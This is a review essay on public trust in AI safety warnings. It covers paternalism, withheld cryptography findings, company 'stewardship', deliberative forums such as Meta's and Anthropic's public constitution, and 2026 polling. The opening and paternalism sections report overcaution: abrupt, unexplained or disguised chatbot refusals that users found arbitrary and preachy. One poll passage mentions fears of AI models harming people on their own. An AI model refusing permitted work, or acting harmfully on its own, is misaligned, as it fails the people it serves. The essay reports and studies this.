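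*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper on distressed users, quotes people who found abrupt refusals "arbitrary" and felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". Some felt rejected. These accounts show that refusals can hurt, but not how often they do. Li and colleagues studied only the models' words, and Zheng and colleagues asked users about the replies but not about the company behind them. A preachy chatbot could plausibly make users distrust its maker, but this hasn't been tested.

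### Models and findings held back from the public

When a company withholds a whole model, users have no model to argue with. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 met some of Tyler's standards. The company gave its reasons, admitted its doubts, and promised to discuss the policy again within six months. By August 2019 it was letting four research organisations study the full model. But OpenAI decided what was too dangerous and who could study the model, and people outside those organisations had little say.

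On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, did not name the affected algorithms, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

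They did tell the public some useful things. They wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. They urged everyone to move to those standards and promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They also explained that they look for such weaknesses because finding them early gives defenders time to act. They left the reason for secrecy mostly unstated, though readers could easily guess that the details might help attackers.

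Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding details of the encryption flaws their models found to keep them from potential attackers, and they can't do that while telling everyone else. This differs from the paternalism of a helmet law, which protects people from their own choices. The companies also gave people advice to act on, which they would not have done if they thought the public too fragile for bad news. The complaint that fits is that they claimed a right to decide who gets the details. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult.

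Readers also have to take the reassurance on trust. The Rupture Brief reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A threat can be significant without being immediate, so both statements could be true, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. The companies consulted only one government, although people everywhere depend on the same mathematics.

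Security researchers often report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publish the details after a deadline, commonly 90 days. A mathematical weakness in systems worldwide would need much longer, but the companies gave no date. They could commit to one, or let independent cryptographers from several countries inspect the findings and say publicly whether the secrecy was justified. Either step would make it easier to see the decision as temporary and open to challenge. How the public reacted to the announcement is not yet known.

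### Who appointed the stewards?

The cryptography statement is one example of a broader habit that De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined in *What is Safety?*. They collected 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by July 2025, including policy announcements, help pages and opinion pieces. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language makes some arrangements of power seem natural. They coded what the documents covered, then how the companies justified their role, and finally compared the patterns.

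De and colleagues found that the companies presented themselves as the proper stewards of AI. OpenAI wrote that its primary duty was to humanity, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with the technology's effects on society. By that reasoning, only those who build AI are qualified to look after everyone else's interests. The companies divided responsibility for safety among themselves, governments, users and civil society, but left it unclear who would face the consequences if AI did harm. They welcomed limited regulation. Anthropic wanted it to be "surgical", and Google warned that the wrong liability rules could stifle innovation.

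A steward normally looks after something that belongs to others and has to answer to them for it. If De and colleagues are right, the companies claim to be stewards without being accountable in this way, which would make the charge of paternalism hard to rebut. But their reading depends on interpretation. Google also wrote that leaving some of the most transformative uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues think that by treating these cases as exceptional, Google strengthened its claim to govern the rest. A less suspicious reader could take the remark as a real concession, and discourse analysis has no test to show which reading is right. De and colleagues also did not study whether ordinary readers notice any of this. The documents also predate Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators, which would at least let outsiders see what Anthropic does.

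Other critics extend the complaint from companies to the whole field. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, takes up the suggestion that AI safety is better understood as a community than as a concept. He describes a well-funded, well-connected group that is preoccupied with extinction and increasingly sets the terms of debate. He fears that if politicians treat every concern as a safety issue, campaigners who want to challenge surveillance and the loss of workers' power will end up arguing about audits and reporting requirements. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in Science, argues that a purely technical agenda can't deal with the dangers, because they also depend on how people and institutions use AI.

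Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes what this is like inside policy meetings. He writes that people who expect AI to match human intelligence, whom he calls well-meaning experts, have shaped the vocabulary over time, and that anyone who uses other terms marks himself as an outsider. Participants apologise before they voice a doubt. His low opinion of AI's abilities has aged badly, but his point about vocabulary doesn't depend on it. Grace and colleagues' survey shows that worry about extinction extends well beyond a small clique of researchers, but it doesn't address Chen and Salvaggio's question of who gets to define the problem.

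Some writers on the American right see AI safety warnings as a bid for control. Strom (2026) offers a version of the regulatory capture theory in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, arguing that AI companies are spreading fear to create a cartel that is too big to fail. He adds that Democrats will support them in exchange for power over what AI presents as reality. He calls this the Covid playbook, in which frightened people accept things they would normally refuse. The conservative magazine The New American published Dragu's *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (2026) with a subtitle about whether the warnings were "an excuse for global control".

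Events have not closely matched Strom's account, since the officials whom Anthropic and OpenAI consulted about cryptography work for a Republican president. But he also points out that engineers steer what a chatbot will and won't say. Anyone who has had a lecture from a chatbot has seen this steering, and may find it easier to believe that the same people want to manage public opinion.

Some people compare AI warnings to the pandemic without suspecting a plot. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, mainly argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, Joe Biden's competition regulator, had both said something similar. His disagreement is about which rules are needed, and a government could accept his position without deciding that anyone had lied.

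### Protection that people want

A protective measure isn't an imposition just because critics call it one. In Politico's September poll, more Americans wanted to pause AI development than to continue it, so on that question a government might override the public by doing nothing.

People also accept much guidance about their own lives. Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein, in *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), surveyed people in six European countries about 15 nudges, measures that steer choices without forbidding any. Majorities approved of most of them, including calorie labels. They objected to some that influenced people without their knowledge or took their money by default, such as subliminal advertisements against smoking in cinemas. Sunstein is a leading advocate of nudges, and it's easy to approve of a calorie label if you think it's for other people. Still, the results suggest that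 the public dislikes manipulation more than help. If so, people will probably object less to a chatbot warning, which is visible like a calorie label, than to a refusal disguised as an answer, which is hidden like a subliminal advertisement.

The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that many safety rules restrain companies. A law that makes AI developers test their models or report accidents doesn't treat the public as children, just as a hygiene law for restaurants doesn't treat diners that way. But a rule that restrains companies can still be paternalistic. Dworkin uses the term "impure paternalism" for rules that restrict one group to protect another group from its own choices, such as a ban on making cigarettes. A law against selling companion chatbots to adults would be paternalistic in this way. A law against building a system that might kill everyone would not be, because most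 of the people it protects never chose to take the risk.

This reply is a good defense of the rules but a weaker one of the people who propose them. A chief executive can support a law that restrains only his own industry and still talk as if nobody else were competent to discuss it.

### Where the charge is likeliest to stick

Some of the conditions that invite the charge have been tested with chatbots. The rest come from other fields or from argument.

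| The charge is likelier when | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The message sounds like an order | Tested with a chatbot's lifestyle advice, and widely in health messages; not with warnings about AI |
| A refusal comes without a reason | Tested with chatbots, though the studies measured satisfaction and frustration, not paternalism |
| Refusals are frequent, even with reasons | Tested with chatbots that lacked information; not with safety refusals |
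| The measure protects people from their own choices | Borrowed from philosophy |
| The measure works by concealment | Borrowed from surveys on nudges |
| The people affected have no say | Borrowed from research on courts, police and work |
| The speaker decides alone, with no deadline or outside check | Inferred from research on fair procedures |

Researchers could fill the largest gap fairly cheaply. They could show some people the cryptography statement as the companies published it, show others a version with a publication date and an independent review added, and ask both groups whether the companies had the right to keep the findings secret. They should also ask how much people trust the companies, since someone can be glad the findings were kept secret and still object to these companies being the ones to keep them.

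## Does consulting the public build trust?

A company that decides alone how much risk is acceptable invites the complaint that it didn't consult the people affected, and the obvious remedy is to consult them. People who take part in a well-run consultation generally like it. Those who don't take part seem more willing to accept a decision if citizens like themselves helped make it and the authorities followed those citizens' advice. AI companies have sponsored several such exercises since 2023, but none seems to have shown that consulting the public made people trust the company more.

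### From telling to asking

Critics of the deficit model, which blames disagreement with experts on ignorance, wanted scientists and officials to listen as well as explain. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (2005), by Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer, divides public engagement into communication, consultation and participation. In communication, the sponsor informs the public, for instance with a leaflet. In consultation, the public informs the sponsor, for instance by filling in a questionnaire. In participation, they talk to each other, and either may change its mind.

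Much of the research on participation concerns minipublics, which are groups of citizens (usually chosen by lot) who study a question, discuss it and give a judgement. They range from councils of about 15 people who meet for a day or two to gatherings of several hundred. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual steps. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the final group matches the population in traits such as age, gender and social class. The members read briefing papers and question experts. They discuss what they have learned, usually in small groups with someone to stop the loudest members from taking over, and agree on recommendations. The government or company that set the task should then say which it will adopt and why.

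In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, members answer the same questions before and after discussions, and the organisers report how opinions changed. Members don't have to agree on anything. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites research by Fishkin and others in which average opinions often changed substantially, members learned a good deal, and political opponents moved closer together on complex policy questions. By contrast, in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, people read two paragraphs of balanced information on their own and their opinions divided. Having to talk to people who disagree may explain the difference, though the topics also differed.

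### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially. It first paid for a national debate called GM Nation?, which an independent board ran. The board began with workshops where members of the public helped choose the questions. For six weeks that summer, anyone could attend one of about 675 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and 54% of them said they never wanted the crops grown in Britain.

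The participants selected themselves, so this was not a minipublic. The board knew that people who volunteered to debate modified maize might not be typical, so it also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about the issue, and met again. They were less hostile than the volunteers at the start and came to see some possible benefits, but their worries hardened as they learned more.

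The board concluded that the wider public was not so different from the people who took part. The debate's independent evaluators, who included Rowe, Tom Horlick-Jones and Nick Pidgeon, thought this went beyond the evidence. They considered the debate an important experiment, but said it had too little time and money and mostly attracted people who were already engaged. In the MORI survey from that summer, more people were neutral about genetically modified food than opposed to it. The survey and the debate used different questions, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but neutral people seem mostly to have stayed away from the debate. About seven in ten people had never heard of it, so it can't have done much to build their trust.

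The debate's effect on policy was also disputed. The government had promised to respond to the debate, but had not said how much weight it would give it alongside a scientific review, an economic study and field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. The first results of those trials came out after the meetings had ended. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, rejected a blanket ban. She approved one modified maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed the beet and oilseed rape that had done badly in the trials. Within weeks Bayer, which made the maize, abandoned the crop because it thought the conditions made it uneconomic.

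People who had told the government never to allow such crops could reasonably feel ignored. Defenders of the debate could say it had made ministers more cautious. The debate's influence is hard to judge, because Beckett could have reached the same decision from the wildlife trials alone.

### How outsiders react

Few people ever sit in a minipublic, so its effect on public trust depends mainly on people who only hear about it. Researchers test this by describing a decision to a sample of the public and varying whether a minipublic was involved. Germann's *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports such an experiment with 1,308 people. Involving a minipublic could substantially increase the perceived legitimacy of the process, but even minor biases in its membership lowered perceived legitimacy.

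People who don't take part in a consultation seem to want to see people like themselves among those who do. *How minipublics can help democracy* (Van Dijk, Pow and Marien) reports that people support a minipublic and its conclusions more when they see its members as "people like them". Other researchers ran an experiment based on a climate assembly that Luxembourg's government commissioned in 2022. People who had been neutral about such assemblies or opposed to them became more willing to accept the outcome when they learned that the assembly fairly represented groups they belonged to. The organisers of GM Nation? could not claim that its participants fairly represented the public, and neither could an AI company that consulted only its keenest users.

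A government can also ask for advice and then ignore it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, pointed out that existing studies had not considered the damage this might do. In an online experiment in Belgium, 3,102 people read about an imaginary minipublic on transport whose recommendations the government adopted fully, partly or not at all. The researchers measured political support by asking about the decision maker, the process and the outcome. Compared with a decision by elected politicians alone, full adoption tended to raise support, while rejection lowered it. A government that rejects the advice it asked for may therefore have less support than if it had not consulted the public.

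In 2019 Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to work out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He then rejected three of them, and his government weakened others. At their final meeting in February 2021, the citizens rated the government's response 3.3 out of ten on average.

People who dislike the outcome are the hardest to win over. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research suggesting that people accept even unfavourable decisions more willingly if they think the process was fair and inclusive. Research on courts and police suggests the same. But Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), found across a large number of experiments that getting the outcome one wanted mattered far more than the procedure. These findings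 can both be true, because a fair process may make people who wanted AI development paused less disappointed without leading them to accept that it will continue.

Bächtiger's *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* describes experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people found minipublics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power. People who had taken part in one were more willing to do so, as were those who trusted other citizens but not politicians. Graham (2026) notes that researchers know little about how the effect of a citizens' assembly on the public compares with that of experts, polls or public meetings, so it is unclear whether an assembly does more for legitimacy than these cheaper sources of advice.

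### Meta's forums on chatbots, agents and glasses

Meta sponsored a deliberative poll on AI each year from 2023 to 2025 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 forum. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 spent a weekend discussing online how chatbots should behave. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened if anyone was rude. Another 1,108 people answered both sets of questions without joining the discussions.

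The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, by 4.1 to 8.8 percentage points. These figures only compare participants with their own earlier answers. For 36 questions about how chatbots should work, Chang and colleagues also subtracted the change among people who had not taken part, which is a better test. Of the resulting 144 comparisons across the four countries, 30 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the discussions evidently changed some opinions. The biggest change was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points on an eleven-point scale, relative to people who had not taken part.

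Meta published the results in April 2024. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, said its teams had been reviewing the findings, which could help them plan future work. She did not name any changes Meta had made because of them.

The next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents. The share of participants with a positive view of AI rose in all five countries that took part, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. In November 2025, Meta held a third forum, on AI glasses, which it sells. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), 319 Americans took part, and the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%.

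Those Americans still had a less favourable view after the event than the 2023 participants had before theirs, when the figure was 49.8%. The drop between the two forums was therefore larger than the rise during the second. Something other than the discussion may also have contributed to the nine-point rise. A control group answered both sets of questions again, but the Lab compared its answers only with those the participants gave before the event.

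Nobody reported asking the participants whether they trusted Meta. The nearest question was about who should decide how people use AI glasses in public.

| Proposal for AI glasses in public | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| People decide for themselves | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| Governments decide | 31.6% | 38.9% |
| There are no rules | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Companies decide | 22.7% | 23.9% |
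| The AI assistant in the glasses decides | 21.5% | 19.6% |

After an event Meta organised, fewer than a quarter of the participants would let companies make the rules. They weren't keen on governments making them either, and many doubted governments' motives and competence. Support for government control rose by 7.3 points, but the share with no opinion fell by almost the same amount, and the average rating barely changed. Only the average rating for having no rules changed by more than chance could easily explain, and participants came away wanting rules of some sort.

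Most participants (87%) called the event valuable, although 20% agreed that the discussion software had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They learned what terms meant more readily than how AI works. The share who could correctly describe frontier AI, the most advanced kind, rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who could say what data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

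In the same month, six companies including Meta and Microsoft sponsored a larger forum on AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the discussions among 503 people in the United States and India. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, though they were more open to those if the user had to approve the final step. Fishkin said that involving the public was "building trust", but the announcement gives no measurements of trust. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted but reports no resulting change to any product.

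### A public constitution and a panel of eleven

Anthropic did more with the public's answers, because it trained a model on them. Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* mentions the project. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans draft a constitution, Anthropic's name for the principles it trains its models to follow. In 2023 the participants used a website called Polis to make more than 1,100 suggestions and vote on one another's, but they did not meet or talk.

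Anthropic turned the most widely supported suggestions into a constitution that overlapped with its own by about half, then trained a small version of Claude on each. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This was a small change, but outsiders can point to it. Anthropic didn't test whether people trusted the company more because it had consulted the public.

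In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) call this project and Meta's forums promising first steps that could lead to more public involvement and trust. They argue for democratic control of AI, and their prediction about trust is still untested.

Britain's People's Panel on AI was independent of the AI companies and much smaller. Connected by Data, a campaign group, ran it in November 2023, at the time of the government's safety summit at Bletchley Park. Eleven people chosen by lot spent several days in London attending talks on AI, questioning experts and discussing what they heard. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI, help for workers whose jobs it changes, and more panels like theirs. The members' opinions may well have changed, but a survey of 11 people could not show much about public trust. The government had not commissioned the panel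 and did not have to respond. Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to make citizens' deliberation part of international talks on AI.

The Collective Intelligence Project has moved on to Global Dialogues, which ask people in many countries about AI. *Democracy and AI*, its review of the year, reports that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. That may reflect confidence in AI or a low opinion of local politicians. The Project says partners including Meta and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results, partly to decide what to test AI systems for.

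### Stories and opinions

Most people only hear about a consultation second-hand, so it matters how the organisers report what participants said. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, worked with a large American school district that was considering redrawing its school boundaries, which infuriated some parents. They used AI to combine 2,480 comments into first-person stories, checked the stories and published 124.

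In a 2025 experiment, 198 parents from across the United States each read four texts, two in favour of changing school boundaries and two against. Some parents read stories based mainly on experience, some read stories based mainly on opinion, and others read a mixture or lightly edited comments. On five-point scales, trust in the people behind the stories averaged 3.64 among parents who read about experiences and 3.26 among those who read opinions. Respect averaged 3.72 and 3.29 in the same two groups. But parents who read about experiences were no more likely than the others to change their own position.

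This suggests that an AI researcher would earn more trust by describing what she saw a model do than by saying that AI is dangerous, even if she won no more support for regulation. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI warnings. She would also have to write the story herself, because when Overney and colleagues revealed that AI had written the stories, some readers were upset, especially those who had read about experiences.

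The experiment measured trust in fellow parents, not in the school district, but interviews with 21 people from the district give some evidence about the latter. Their views of the consultation, and of the people running it, generally matched their views of redrawing the boundaries. One critic said the officials would listen to people's gripes and then "Throw them in a closet. Shut the door." Frewer and colleagues found much the same with genetically modified food. People who already dislike AI may see a company's public forum as one more sales technique.

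### Objections and replies

Some critics object that minipublics are too small. If one person in ten holds a certain view, 31% of randomly drawn panels of 11 will include nobody who holds it. Defenders reply that minipublics are valuable because they show which reasons persuade people who have had time to think, and that they aren't meant to be opinion polls. Meta's forums were large enough to avoid this problem, but their makeup still depended on who agreed to take part. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed in 2023 took part, and all of them had already signed up to answer online surveys. Chang and colleagues adjusted the results for age, gender and education and considered them valid for each country's whole population, but that adjustment can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among participants.

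The sponsor usually sets the question too. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum and asked how chatbots should behave, not whether it should be building them. Independent advisers check the briefing papers for balance, but that doesn't help someone who would rather discuss a different question. GM Nation? handled this better by letting members of the public help frame the debate. Organisers can also choose a subject that isn't a company's product. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in Colorado's AI law, including the legal duties of companies that build or use AI to make decisions about people.

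The most damaging objection is that companies consult people for the publicity. Sherry Arnstein, an American planning expert, argued in 1969 that consultation is tokenism without any assurance that officials will act on it. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that have commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* raises the question of whether to be "excited or worried" about the trend. It came as governments were considering how to regulate the industry. OpenAI, which funded such experiments in 2023, said they were meant to complement government regulation, not replace it.

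The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that worked on Meta's forums, replies that the forums are feasible, produce good discussions and lead to "concrete and actionable recommendations". But it is defending its own work, and companies may not act on a recommendation even if it is actionable. Companies would have a better answer if they committed beforehand to publicly accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons, by a set date. If the Belgian result applies to companies, they would still lose support by rejecting most of the advice.

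Minipublics also cost money and take time. Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together for six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000, a large sum for a charity but not for a leading AI company. Speed is the more serious problem. Meta's first AI forum met in October 2023 and its results came out the following April. By October 2024, when Meta held the next one, the industry had begun moving from chatbots to agents. Broxmeyer says this is why the forums concentrate on principles, which last longer than products. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, suggests using AI to consult large numbers of people quickly, while a slower deliberation runs for several years and improves on the result.

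Landemore has since proposed a far more ambitious minipublic in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. They argue that companies and governments would all gain from slowing down together, but that each fears the others will race ahead. To trust one another, the companies and governments need proof, from a witness they all believe, that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace. Outside evaluators who are engaged by the companies and judge by limits the companies set will not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments.

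The assembly's independence would address the complaint that sponsors control the question, but it would also mean that no government had promised to follow its advice.

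## Does distrust of the speakers weaken support for AI safety rules?

Safety rules usually need voters' support, or at least their consent, so lost trust would do the most political damage if people who distrust the speakers also turned against the rules those speakers want.

Some critics expect distrust of the speakers to weaken support for safety rules, and Donald Trump did reject both the warnings and new rules in September 2026. But distrust of the companies could also make people want more outside control, as it seems to have done for Evan Greer of Fight for the Future.

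The effect of distrust on support for safety rules probably depends on whether people have reasons to believe in the danger other than the executives' word. It also depends on the rule, because a voluntary code that companies police themselves requires much more trust in those companies than inspection by outsiders does.

### Relying on an institution you doubt

People can rely on an institution and doubt it at the same time. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared what people in Britain thought of the government's handling of five risks, including climate change, radioactive waste and genetically modified food. For every risk, the answers grouped along much the same two dimensions. One was general trust, which covered qualities such as competence and openness. The other was scepticism about how the government makes and carries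 out its policies.

Trust and scepticism are separate dimensions, so a person can score high on both. Poortinga and Pidgeon called this combination critical trust, and Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls developed it into a conceptual model in *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions* (2007). For example, rail passengers show critical trust if they rely on a safety inspectorate but complain that it is short of money and warns companies before it visits. Passengers who accept everything the inspectorate tells them score high only on trust, and cynics only on scepticism.

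Critical trust may be fairly common. In *Social Divisions of Trust*, Taylor-Gooby reviewed research from several disciplines and concluded that scepticism was increasingly replacing deference to officials and experts. Interviewees in *Tangled Webs of Trust*, a study of risk regulation, based their trust on competence and relevant expertise. Similarly, a voter could think an AI regulator is slow and too friendly with industry, but still has enough expertise to be worth having.

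### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the weeks after the September warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most useful results. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), from 8 October, describes one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

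| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac | Making AI developers meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
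| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | Worried that they have not 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI's development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports similar views. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

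In Quinnipiac's poll, distrust of AI leaders and support for rules very often went together. Out of every 100 people, 74 had little or no trust in the leaders and 86 supported the safety standards. Even if the other 26 people all supported the standards, at least 60 of the supporters must have distrusted the leaders. If sampling error had inflated both figures by 3.5 points, the overlap would still be at least 53. By the same reasoning, at least 47 people in 100 distrusted the leaders and were also concerned about human survival, a fear that several of those leaders had just expressed.

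Distrust doesn't generally destroy support for safety standards, since at least 60 of the 74 distrustful people (81%) were in favour. But we can't tell from the totals whether distrust raises or lowers support. If all 26 of the others supported the standards, support was lower among distrustful people, at 81%. If all 74 distrustful people supported them, support was much lower among the others, at 12 of 26 (46%).

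The word "independent" probably helped too. People who distrust AI executives have an obvious reason to like standards that someone else sets, and they might feel differently about standards the executives wrote.

### Do distrustful people want more rules or fewer?

Support for AI rules went with lower trust in AI in a 2025 Gallup survey that asked the same people about both. Among Americans who wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, 30% trusted AI somewhat or fully, compared with 56% of those who wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible.

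*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) covers trust in companies and governments as well as in the technology, using a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People with less trust in AI companies, or in AI itself, were more likely to support regulation, as were people with more trust in the government's ability to regulate AI.

These are correlations, and people who already want strict rules may judge the companies more harshly for that reason. Still, people who distrusted the companies tended to support regulation more, when they should have supported it less if distrust usually spread to regulation, as critics fear.

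Suspicion of AI companies' motives may weaken support for safety rules more when the companies write the rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their industry were primarily designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they were primarily meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure. Yet 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before their release, so at least 32% supported the review while believing that the companies' proposals were primarily self-serving.

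This leaves the critics with the narrower claim that a rule loses support when people think of it as the companies' idea. Verasight did not test that, but researchers could easily do so by describing the same bill to two random groups and telling only one that OpenAI and Anthropic support it.

The claim could matter for the agreement Trump announced on 29 September, in which technology executives accepted voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, instead of new federal rules. In a June poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, and the option of no regulation lost every comparison. The institute campaigns for such standards and chose the alternatives, so the poll is weaker evidence than one from a neutral pollster.

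None of these surveys measures trust in the academics and campaigners who warn about AI, and their questions about company leaders are broad. YouGov's 13 November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), covered the leaders of major AI companies as a group. A respondent might rate them untrustworthy because of their warnings, or because of layoffs, privacy concerns or a dislike of Elon Musk.

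### Did the warnings cause the distrust?

If the September warnings had greatly changed public opinion, polls from before and after them should differ. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports the earlier Quinnipiac figures on harm, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports the February figure on speed.

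| Opinion | Before the September warnings | After them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| AI is advancing too fast (Pew before, AP-NORC after) | 63% in February 2026 | 64% |
| Would oppose a new data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65% in March 2026 | 72% |

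Expectations of harm rose sharply in the year before March 2026 and then stayed about the same. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll put negative views at their highest level since the poll first asked that question in March, but a change of that size between two ordinary polls could be chance. Pew and AP-NORC used different wording, so their near-identical figures are only roughly comparable. The polls show little sign of a sudden change in September, but companies had been issuing warnings for years, and those warnings could have contributed to the earlier rise.

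Trust had also been falling before September. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling firm Morning Consult, found that the share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands, the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the decline began amid bad headlines about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on privacy and mental health. Any link to those headlines is inferred from timing, and the same reasoning could be used to blame the warnings.

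Other figures in his report fit poorly with the idea that warnings are the main cause. Anthropic is closely associated with the warnings, but its net trust rose by 1.4 points in the year to April 2026, while Meta AI's fell by 5 and xAI's by 5.5. Trust in ChatGPT fell slightly in the United States but rose in Britain and India, where people could read the same warnings. These comparisons are only weak evidence, because about 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic and newspapers in different countries may have covered the warnings to different extents.

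A third of Americans also agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, and only 13% thought the companies were upfront about their products' risks and limitations. This suggests many people want the companies to be more candid. But Morning Consult did not include a statement that companies exaggerate the risks, so respondents who believed this could not say so.

Young adults' distrust of particular AI executives doesn't closely match how much those executives warn about AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an August survey that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. It found that 71% distrusted Mark Zuckerberg, 70% Elon Musk and 69% Sam Altman, although Zuckerberg had said much less about human extinction than the other two.

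For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed many of the same people in February–March and again in June–July 2026, which measures change better than surveying two separate samples. Opinions changed most on data centres, with opposition to new ones nearby rising by about 12 points. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, which could be chance, and expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed.

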